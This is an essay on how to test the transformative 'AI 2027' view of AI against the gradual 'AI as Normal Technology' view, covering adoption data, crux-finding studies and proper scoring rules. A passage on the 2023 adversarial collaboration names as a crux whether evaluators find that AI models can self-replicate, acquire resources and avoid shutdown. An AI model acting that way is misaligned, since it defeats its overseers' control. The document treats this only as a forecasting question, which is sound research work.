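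The two sides also disagree about how much this step matters. The AI Futures Project considers it the main point of disagreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

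### The four stages of the gradual view

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. The examples in the table come from slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Research, data and computing power |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable and useful |
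| Early adoption | People build simple apps with AI | Learning new skills and habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Reorganizing firms and changing laws |

The slowest stages determine how long the whole process takes. If the four stages took 2, 3, 5 and 20 years in sequence, society would change after 30 years, and inventing the methods instantly would reduce that only to 28.

This gives the gradual view an advantage, because every step in *AI 2027* has to go quickly and one slow stage is enough to delay the outcome. But the advantage shrinks if the obstacles have a common solution, such as an AI that can learn any job.

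Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the early stages depend on the later ones, because AI has to learn from real-world use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers needed data from real roads and had to expand each trial slowly for safety.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The long wait for self-driving cars therefore shows how much data current AI needs, and future systems may need less. One reader, who has taught people to ride motorcycles, objected that beginners seem to get many of the movements right without any examples. Evolution may have already given people much of the skill, which would make human learning a poor guide to how little data a machine could learn from.

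The gradual view would be hard to defend if AI began learning unfamiliar jobs from a few real attempts, but not if it only scored higher on existing tests. Narayanan and Kapoor say a major breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make people doubt their view, because they expect even fast progress to have slow effects.

### How quickly people are adopting AI

The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety concerns are a major reason, since complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

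According to the AI Futures Project, these examples are weak evidence about language models, because individuals can start using them without asking their institutions. It cites studies in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. On this view, how quickly AI spreads depends much more on the boldest users than on the most cautious hospitals.

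Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures combine trivial uses with serious ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys give very different impressions of how far medicine has changed, but they don't necessarily conflict, because "clinical decisions" may cover much more than diagnosis.

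Figures for the whole workforce are open to the same dispute. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Anthropic sells AI, but its figure is close to an independent estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of those adults used it little, since the same estimate put AI's share of work hours at only 0.5% to 3.5%.

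Narayanan and Kapoor think hours of use and type of use are better measures than the number of users. The AI Futures Project objects that Amazon has changed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. It prefers to measure how much customers pay.

Average adoption may also be the wrong test for most of *AI 2027*, because the scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. The US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, a step the scenario had placed in late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't show that armed forces will adopt it slowly. Slow adoption by ordinary firms would count against only the last of the scenario's five steps.

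It is unclear whether much better AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption, as defenders of explosive growth argue. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious. More intelligence may not help when the problem is getting institutions to act. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies too, but no system has yet been capable enough to test this.

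### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the authors together to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025.

The article relies on a demanding definition of "strong AGI": AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will behave largely as a normal technology until then. When it automates one task, people will move to others, and the tasks it can't do will limit the gains. (The *AI 2027* authors add that this might stop being true somewhat before strong AGI.)

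They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't think scaling up models in a laboratory can produce strong AGI, because such a system would have to learn from the real world, only as fast as real-world events allow. If strong AGI came gradually over a longer period, they think their framework might still help.

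Neither group thinks high benchmark scores would show which view is right. Both think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, because a system can do a task well on average and still occasionally fail in a way no travel agent would.

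The groups draw different conclusions from this gap. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure professional work very poorly, and they conclude that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *Lab vs. Life*, an article about their essay, explains that the easiest tasks to score tend to leave out the context that makes real work difficult. *AI 2027* also describes a gap, but a smaller one, and treats some tests of AI research as important evidence that automation is approaching.

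### Why this agreement makes a test difficult

Evidence helps decide between the transformative and gradual views only if supporters of one considered it clearly more likely than supporters of the other did. If both groups expect AI to beat experts on a benchmark, its success is no reason to prefer either view. Nor is an AI agent booking the wrong flight, if both groups expect such mistakes.

An event that surprises both groups may not favor either view. In their joint article, they expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reported in November 2026, if it holds up, comes close to contradicting this, although a person worked on it with Claude. It would show that both groups were too cautious about mathematics, but not how quickly the economy will change.

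It is also hard to say exactly what the gradual view predicts. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think people's choices can lead to very different futures and scenarios so far ahead mean little. They also call the core of their thesis almost tautological to those who share it. A test can't refute a claim that is nearly true by definition, so it has to focus on the pace of change, where they can be wrong.

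One of the firmer predictions in "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The paper argues that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that skilled teams with simple tools are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to fall at the current human level, since people have kept finding better forecasters and better methods. Researchers can test this disagreement, although an AI could be an excellent forecaster without transforming the economy.

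The two groups disagree most clearly about whether strong AGI will arrive within a decade. If companies build and deploy it by 2035, the gradual view fails by its proponents' own standard. If they don't, that would only weaken the transformative view, because Lifland's median in November 2025 was 2035, so he thought a later date about as likely as an earlier one.

A test over a shorter period may have become more useful since the joint article. In that article, the two groups agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would still look basically familiar early that year. But the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. If the project keeps to that forecast, the two groups now expect noticeably different things within about two years.

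### Positions that fit neither view

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a middle position can easily become inconsistent, because the two views explain social change so differently. But some combinations make sense, such as expecting AI to improve quickly and spread slowly. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey came close to this in their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario. Someone could also expect a laboratory to build strong AGI by 2030 and society to need another forty years to absorb it. That person would accept the first four steps of *AI 2027* and reject the fifth, but would disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what a laboratory can build.

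Transformation could also come late but suddenly. A forecaster who expects strong AGI in 2050, followed by rapid upheaval, would make much the same predictions for 2035 as Narayanan and Kapoor, so a test that ended in 2035 couldn't distinguish the two views.

AI could also automate much of AI research without causing an explosion. A reader of the Asterisk article asked what would happen if AI did 60% to 70% of research tasks while people still supplied the important new ideas. If those tasks took 70% of researchers' time, automating them completely would make research at most 3.3 times as fast. Progress might look like the opening of *AI 2027* for a while, but the later steps wouldn't follow.

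Other critics question how forecasters think about society. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object that many writers treat AGI as a substance that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Their objection is a reason to doubt the last step in *AI 2027*, but it doesn't imply any particular date for AGI.

People can also judge AI's economic effects separately from its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change the labor market slowly but thinks its cyber and biological risks may justify extraordinary government restrictions. His position is consistent, because an attacker can use a new AI model without waiting for firms to reorganize. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point, but would rather strengthen society's defenses than restrict the models. If people were sorted into only two camps,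 Thompson would be in the same camp as Kapoor and Narayanan on jobs but might be in the other on catastrophes.

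## Choosing questions on which the two views disagree

The transformative and gradual views share many expectations for the next few years, so most questions about AI don't distinguish between them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed sharply about the risk of catastrophe from AI to spend eight weeks looking for questions that could change their minds. Their disagreement wasn't about the pace of change, but their results show how rare such questions are and how to measure how useful a question is.

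### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe their project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the 11 people in the skeptical group were superforecasters. The 11 in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. These are the groups that gave a 32% chance (concerned) and a 1% chance (skeptical) of AI killing more than 60% of humanity.

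The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. Participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Nearly all of these had to resolve by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

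The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and raised their forecast from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours and lowered theirs from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with that drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, because by the end each group could summarize the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

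Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars who took part in 13 completed projects. About 34% of them reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars who gave up partway through might have reported even less change.

### The strongest crux

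The best question the groups found was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of one skeptic with one concerned participant.

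But it would close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, whom they call Yael and Blake:

| Forecast | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds these abilities | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, as things stand | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if it finds them | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
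| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 points |

To work out the gap they should expect in 2030, the researchers combine the two probabilities in the first row into a single figure of about 22%. The expected gap is then roughly

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

This is about one point less than the gap today. (The researchers report 21.5 points.) If METR found these abilities, both Yael and Blake would worry more, and their forecasts would move further apart. The gap would narrow only if METR did not find them, mainly because Yael would worry less.

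By her own numbers, Yael shouldn't expect any narrowing, because her two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, average to the 22.9% she gives now. The calculation produces a one-point reduction because it also gives weight to Blake, who thinks the abilities are less likely to appear. So the question is useful largely because the two expect different answers.

The question each group found most informative was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. If at least three did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. A test of the transformative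 view against the gradual view should therefore avoid questions that depend on the judgment of experts whom only one side trusts.

### Where the long-run forecasts came closer

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy.

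Much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole thousand years. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

The two groups also disagreed about adoption. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, for example because it cost too much or governments held it back. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Some skeptics also compared AI to self-driving cars, where the last few difficult tasks have delayed the rest. These arguments resemble the gradual view, although the skeptics' average opinion about catastrophe doesn't imply that they hold it.

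### How much a question would change someone's mind

Rosenberg and colleagues rank questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about a larger question. A question about a shocking event can have little value by this measure if the person is almost certain the event won't happen.

Let u be someone's probability of catastrophe and c their probability that the crux event happens. Let u₁ be their probability of catastrophe if it does and u₀ if it doesn't. The value of information is

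H(u) − [c × H(u₁) + (1 − c) × H(u₀)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for a certainty, and in between it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Alice, one of the report's invented forecasters, gives catastrophe a 20% chance, so her uncertainty is 0.722 bits. She thinks a certain dangerous ability has a 35% chance of appearing by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.707 bits, so learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average. That reduction was typical of the concerned group's better questions. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each participant separately, it typically removed only about 5% of a concerned participant's uncertainty and 10% of a skeptic's.

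Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Participants pointed out that growth had reached that rate in the late 1990s without advanced AI, and many didn't think such growth had much to do with catastrophe.

They also disagreed about what much faster growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten participants would worry more about catastrophe, eight would worry less and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. Growth is therefore a poor crux for debates about danger, though it is central to debates about whether AI will transform the economy.

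### Finding questions by interviewing experts

The 2023 participants may have missed the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to look for such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The interviewer could then ask what would matter next if one of these events happened, which produces a tree of conditional forecasts.

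The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each would change their views. For a fair comparison, they tested 13 of these questions against the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

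The best interview question, about AI causing many deaths while society responds badly, would remove about 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best popular question from forecasting sites would remove 0.28%, and one about machines matching human intelligence would remove 0.14%. People on these sites mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, so it isn't surprising that the answers would be weak evidence about anything else.

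The method is resource-intensive, though, and its scores come from only four to six experts per question. These experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems did something like freeze many people's bank accounts or keep them from voting. When a reader objected that such a scare might push governments to act and so reduce the danger, the researchers cautioned in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that few experts had answered each question.

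The 2023 collaboration gives another reason for caution. In ten-minute forecasts of the risk of catastrophe if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events before 2030, the median among concerned participants was 37%, well above the group's usual estimate. On a version of the question that allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, below the usual estimate. The wording may also have changed, but a measure that depends on such answers can easily rank questions in the wrong order.

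People may also break the problem into different parts. A post on the same forum, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests that forecasters assign their own probabilities to an opponent's chain of events. Here, this would mean asking Narayanan and Kapoor for a probability at each step of *AI 2027*, and asking the *AI 2027* team how long each of the four stages of the gradual view will take. The steps where the two sides differ most would be the best places to look for questions. Public platforms could then supply many more forecasts, as Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) does for four of the most informative questions from the interviews.

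### How much evidence one question can provide

A contest between two views needs a slightly different measure, because it tests which view predicts better, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Suppose the question is whether AI will double the pace of research at a leading AI company by the end of 2028 and sustain that pace for a year. The chance is 60% on the transformative view and 20% on the gradual view.

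Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening under the transformative view and a 20% chance under the gradual view. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, in favor of the transformative view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, in favor of the gradual view. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should give the transformative view a probability of 75% in the first case and 33% in the second.

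Taking the base-2 logarithm of these ratios gives the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds on a view. A "yes" is worth 1.58 bits to the transformative view and a "no" is worth 1 bit to the gradual view. The organizers don't know the answer in advance, so they have to average over both outcomes. If the transformative view's 60% is correct, the expected evidence in its favor is

0.6 × 1.58 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 bits

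If the gradual view's 20% is correct, the expected evidence in its favor is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.58 = 0.48 bits

Even a good question like this one would multiply the odds on the correct view by only about 1.4 or 1.5 on average, so a contest between the two views needs many questions.

Unclear resolution criteria reduce a question's value further. If the judges have a 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, whether the true answer is yes or no, the probability of a "yes" verdict is 58% under the transformative view and 26% under the gradual view. The expected evidence falls by nearly two-fifths, to 0.33 bits if the transformative view is right and 0.30 bits if the gradual view is right. A well-defined question can therefore be the better choice even if the views differ a bit less on it.

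### Candidate questions

The table lists questions in four layers, from what AI can do to how it changes the economy. The predictions are inferences from what supporters of each view have written, and those supporters would have to replace them with their own probabilities. Official figures would come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Census Bureau, which regularly asks firms whether they use AI.

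| Layer | Question | Source | Starting value | Transformative view | Gradual view | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% time horizon at the end of 2028 | METR | 3 hours 6 minutes (May 2026) | More than a working week | More than a working day, perhaps much more | Covers only software tasks, and both views allow fast gains |
| AI research | AI doubles a leading company's research pace for a year by the end of 2028 | Judges with access to company data | Estimates for coding alone run from 1.04 to 4 times | Likely | Unlikely | Nobody sees how fast research would go without AI |
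| AI research | Top AI companies' market value per employee in 2030 | Company reports and valuations | $14.2 million (late 2025) | Several times higher | Near the $20 million LEAP's experts expect | A bubble or a hiring spree could move it |
| Adoption | Share of US firms using AI in 2030 | Census Bureau | Newest release at launch | Nearly all firms | Steady growth, with many firms still outside | Counts light use the same as full automation |
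| Adoption | Share of US work hours that generative AI assists in 2030 | Worker surveys | About 4% | Far above the 18% LEAP's experts expect | 18% or less | Estimates of the starting value run from 1.6% to 6.6% |
| Economy | Average US productivity growth, 2030 to 2032 | BLS | Newest release at launch | Above 4% a year | Below 2.5% a year | Varies with the business cycle |
| Economy | US GDP growth up to 2035 | BEA | 2.4% a year (2021 to 2025) | Above 10% in at least one year | Mostly 2% to 4% | Resolves late, and a rebound from recession can look like a boom |

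For the Census and productivity questions, the organizers should take the starting value from the newest release available when forecasting opens. Old figures can distort the answers, as they may have done for LEAP's question about work hours.

The question about the time horizon is the easiest of these to settle, but a long horizon wouldn't be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect even fast technical progress to have slow effects.

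The number of firms using AI has a similar problem, because someone with the gradual view could expect most firms to use AI lightly by 2030. The number of work hours that involve AI is a better measure, since light use adds little to the total.

### Measuring whether AI speeds up research

The research question gets closest to the main disagreement, but it is the hardest to measure. The existing estimates, from METR's 1.04 times to the 4 times that Anthropic's employees reported, describe only coding, while researchers also have to choose ideas, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results.

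Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI speeds up nothing else. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / s)

where s is the speedup in coding. With s = 4, research goes 1.6 times as fast. With s = 2 the factor is 1.33, and with s = 1.04 it is 1.02. So even the employees' optimistic estimate wouldn't amount to a doubling unless AI also helped with the rest of the work, or coding took up more of the team's time.

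The organizers would also have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that speeds up research. A company that doubles its staff and buys three times as many chips will probably make discoveries faster whether or not AI helps. The cleanest method would be to assign research projects at random to teams with and without AI. But METR has found that people who expect AI to help are less willing to take part in such studies, and the problem will get worse as researchers forget how to work without AI.

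A cheaper option is to agree in advance on several signs, such as time saved in small experiments, the number of projects each researcher finishes and how often people have to step in. Judges whom both sides trust could then decide whether the signs add up to a doubling. They would sometimes be wrong, and the 10% error rate above shows how much their mistakes would weaken the test.

### Early answers or strong evidence

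The 2023 collaboration shows how hard it is to find a question that gives both an early answer and strong evidence. In the table, each group's median forecast stands in for the forecast of a whole view, and the expected evidence is calculated as in the 60% and 20% example.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Bits if the concerned group is right | Bits if the skeptics are right | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
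| "AI coding", about AI's programming ability | 65% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2030 |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2030 |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.35 | 2030 |
| US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.65 | 2030 |
| World growth above 15% in some year | 43% | 2% | 1.46 | 0.68 | 2070 |

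The coding question would be about one-sixtieth as useful as the 60% and 20% example, because both groups expected similar answers. Benchmark questions resolve quickly and rarely cause arguments, but people who hold the transformative and gradual views tend to make similar forecasts on them. These questions were more useful for comparing superforecasters with AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, because those groups disagreed about technical progress.

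The question of whether world growth will pass 15% by 2070 separated the two groups completely. Everyone in the concerned group gave it at least a 15% chance, and no skeptic gave it more than 11.2%. If growth passed 15% in 2035, the concerned group could claim success then, but the skeptics can't be proved right until 2070. Asking about a lower rate by 2030, such as 4%, would give an earlier answer but much weaker evidence, because 4% growth has ordinary explanations too.

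The question about government testing would provide more evidence than any other in the table, and it resolves by 2030. But the answer wouldn't change the median participant's forecast of catastrophe in either group, and would mostly show which group understood American politics better. Choosing questions only by the size of the disagreement would fill a contest with questions like this one, so each question should also correspond to a step in one view's account of how AI will change society.

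Economic results will take years to arrive, but conditional questions can show sooner whether forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up research or about how quickly the economy will respond. The organizers could ask for the probability that US productivity growth will average more than 4% from 2030 to 2032 if AI has doubled the pace of AI research by the end of 2028. Someone who thinks AI will never speed up research that much could still give a high answer, while someone who expects hospitals, courts and factories to delay the economic gains should give a low one. The answers would show this difference even if the research speedup didn't happen, though the organizers couldn't then score them.

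## Scoring the two views against each other

Once supporters of both views have put probabilities on the same questions, the organizers should score the forecasts with proper scoring rules, as LEAP does for its prizes. These rules give forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hedge. The Brier and logarithmic scores are for yes-or-no questions, and the quantile score is for quantities.

### Why honest forecasts get the best expected score

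The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who gives it a 50% chance scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 70% chance of passing some test by 2028. If she says 70%, she expects a score of

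0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%. She expects 0.25 if she reports 90% to sound decisive or 50% to hedge. More generally, if she believes the probability is p and reports f, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p.

Some scoring rules that look as sensible as squared error reward exaggeration. If the organizers used the absolute gap between the forecast f and the outcome x, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by claiming to be certain.

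The logarithmic score, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.88 bits if she reports 70%, 1.10 if she reports 90% and 1 if she reports 50%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. Someone who gave the event a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. A forecaster who gave it no chance gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

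For quantities, people usually forecast several percentiles. If q is the forecast for percentile τ (written as a fraction) and y is the result, the quantile score is

τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For a forecast of the 75th percentile, each point by which the forecast is too low adds 0.75 to the penalty, and each point by which it is too high adds 0.25. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to assist with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of work hours in 2030. Her true 75th percentile is 40%. Her expected penalty is 4.5 if she reports 40%, compared with 6 if she reports 30% and 5 if she reports 50%.

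Squared distance works for yes-or-no questions but not for percentiles. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) applied it to all five percentiles in one of its accuracy measures. In the paper's illustration, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of a temperature in New York. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, the squared distances add up to 1,125. Answering 80 degrees for every percentile would imply unrealistic certainty, yet the total would be only 125, and lower is better. The quantile score, where lower is also better, favors the spread of answers, with a total of 9.5 compared with 12.5.

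Whichever rule the organizers use, both sides have to answer the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes this problem in ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered different questions in 2024. Its comparison therefore depends on an estimate of how much harder one set of questions was than the other.

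### How scores should change beliefs

The logarithmic score also shows how much someone who trusts neither side should change their mind. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the results on the transformative view / probability of the results on the gradual view)

If the questions are independent, the probability of all the results together is the product of their separate probabilities. The fraction is then the product of the likelihood ratios for the individual questions:

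posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

For each question, the probability the transformative side gave to the actual outcome is divided by the probability the gradual side gave to it. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio equals the gradual side's logarithmic score minus the transformative side's, and adding these differences across questions gives the total evidence in bits. If the transformative side's total score is 3 bits lower, for example, the odds shift toward it by a factor of 2³, or 8. Brier scores can't be converted directly into a shift in the odds.

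Suppose the two sides forecast twelve independent questions and give each the same probabilities as in the earlier single question, 60% from the transformative side and 20% from the gradual side. Each event that happens multiplies the odds on the transformative view by 3, and each one that doesn't happen halves them. If k of the twelve events happen, the odds change by a factor of 3ᵏ × (1/2)¹²⁻ᵏ.

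| Events that happen | Shift in the odds | Belief in the transformative view, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 410 to 1 toward the transformative view | 99.8% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.9 to 1 toward the transformative view | 65% | 17% |
| 2 | 114 to 1 toward the gradual view | 0.9% | 0.1% |

If five events happen, the transformative side wins, but neither side will have forecast well. The transformative side's average Brier score would be 0.277 and the gradual side's 0.290, both worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. Likelihood ratios only compare the two views with each other, so they can favor one even when both did badly.

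Twelve independent questions would rarely favor the wrong view. If each event has a 60% chance of happening, as the transformative side forecasts, there is a 6% chance that four or fewer happen, which would favor the gradual view. If each has a 20% chance, as the gradual side forecasts, there is a 7% chance that five or more happen, which would favor the transformative view.

Twelve questions are enough only because the two sides' forecasts are so far apart. If the gradual side had said 50% instead of 20%, it would take about 230 questions to expect as much evidence for the transformative view, assuming that view is correct. Individual forecasters often differ by even less. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

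### When the questions have a common cause

Questions about AI are rarely independent, as the 2022 tournament's four surprises about language models showed. AI companies' revenue, the number of firms using AI and the speed of AI research will probably also rise together or fall short together, so the organizers could count the same evidence twelve times.

A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated questions and 1 for questions that always have the same answer, then n questions carry about as much weight as

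n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With twelve questions and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 12 / 6.5, or about two. If the evidence shrinks in the same proportion, the shift of 410 to 1 becomes about 2.5 to 1. Adding more questions hardly helps, because even a thousand with this correlation would carry the weight of only two.

A better remedy is to ask each side for joint forecasts, meaning the probabilities of combinations of results. Suppose both sides agree that the twelve answers depend on whether AI research speeds up sharply by 2028. If it does, each event has an 80% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. The transformative side gives the speedup a probability of 5/7 and the gradual side gives it 1/7. Their forecasts for each question are still 60% and 20%, but the same results now shift the odds much less:

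| Events that happen | Questions treated as independent | Using the joint forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 410 to 1 toward the transformative view | 5 to 1 toward the transformative view |
| 5 | 1.9 to 1 toward the transformative view | 1.1 to 1 toward the gradual view |
| 2 | 114 to 1 toward the gradual view | 3 to 1 toward the gradual view |

Eight events make it almost certain that the speedup happened. The transformative side thought the speedup was five times as likely as the gradual side did, so more questions of the same kind could never push the odds beyond 5 to 1. To get stronger evidence, the organizers would need questions about outcomes with other causes, such as how quickly hospitals change once capable AI exists.

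Twelve yes-or-no questions have 4,096 possible combinations of answers, far too many to forecast one by one. Each side could instead give a probability for the common cause, then for each event with and without that cause, as in the example. Or each side could give a probability for each number of events from zero to twelve, which takes only 13 probabilities but leaves out which events happen.

The organizers could also let both sides revise their remaining forecasts after each question resolves. If they revise using only the earlier answers, each side's logarithmic scores add up to the score of its joint forecast on all the questions. In practice they would also read the news and each other's forecasts. By the last question they might agree, and the contest would mostly measure how well each side updates.

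### When supporters of a view disagree

Supporters of the same view give different probabilities for an event, so neither view has a single probability to score. Suppose three supporters of the transformative view give 90%, 60% and 30%. Their average forecast is 60%. If the event happens, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the three individual scores average 0.22.

Under the Brier or logarithmic score, the average of a group's forecasts scores at least as well as the group's members do on average, and the improvement is larger when the members disagree more. The organizers should therefore use groups of similar size and combine their forecasts in the same way. Otherwise, a large group whose members disagree widely will have an advantage.

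The best way to combine forecasts may depend on how far ahead the forecasted events are. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a method designed to pool people's separate knowledge did best over 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better over 25. They suggest that disagreement about the distant future is mostly random error, which averaging removes.

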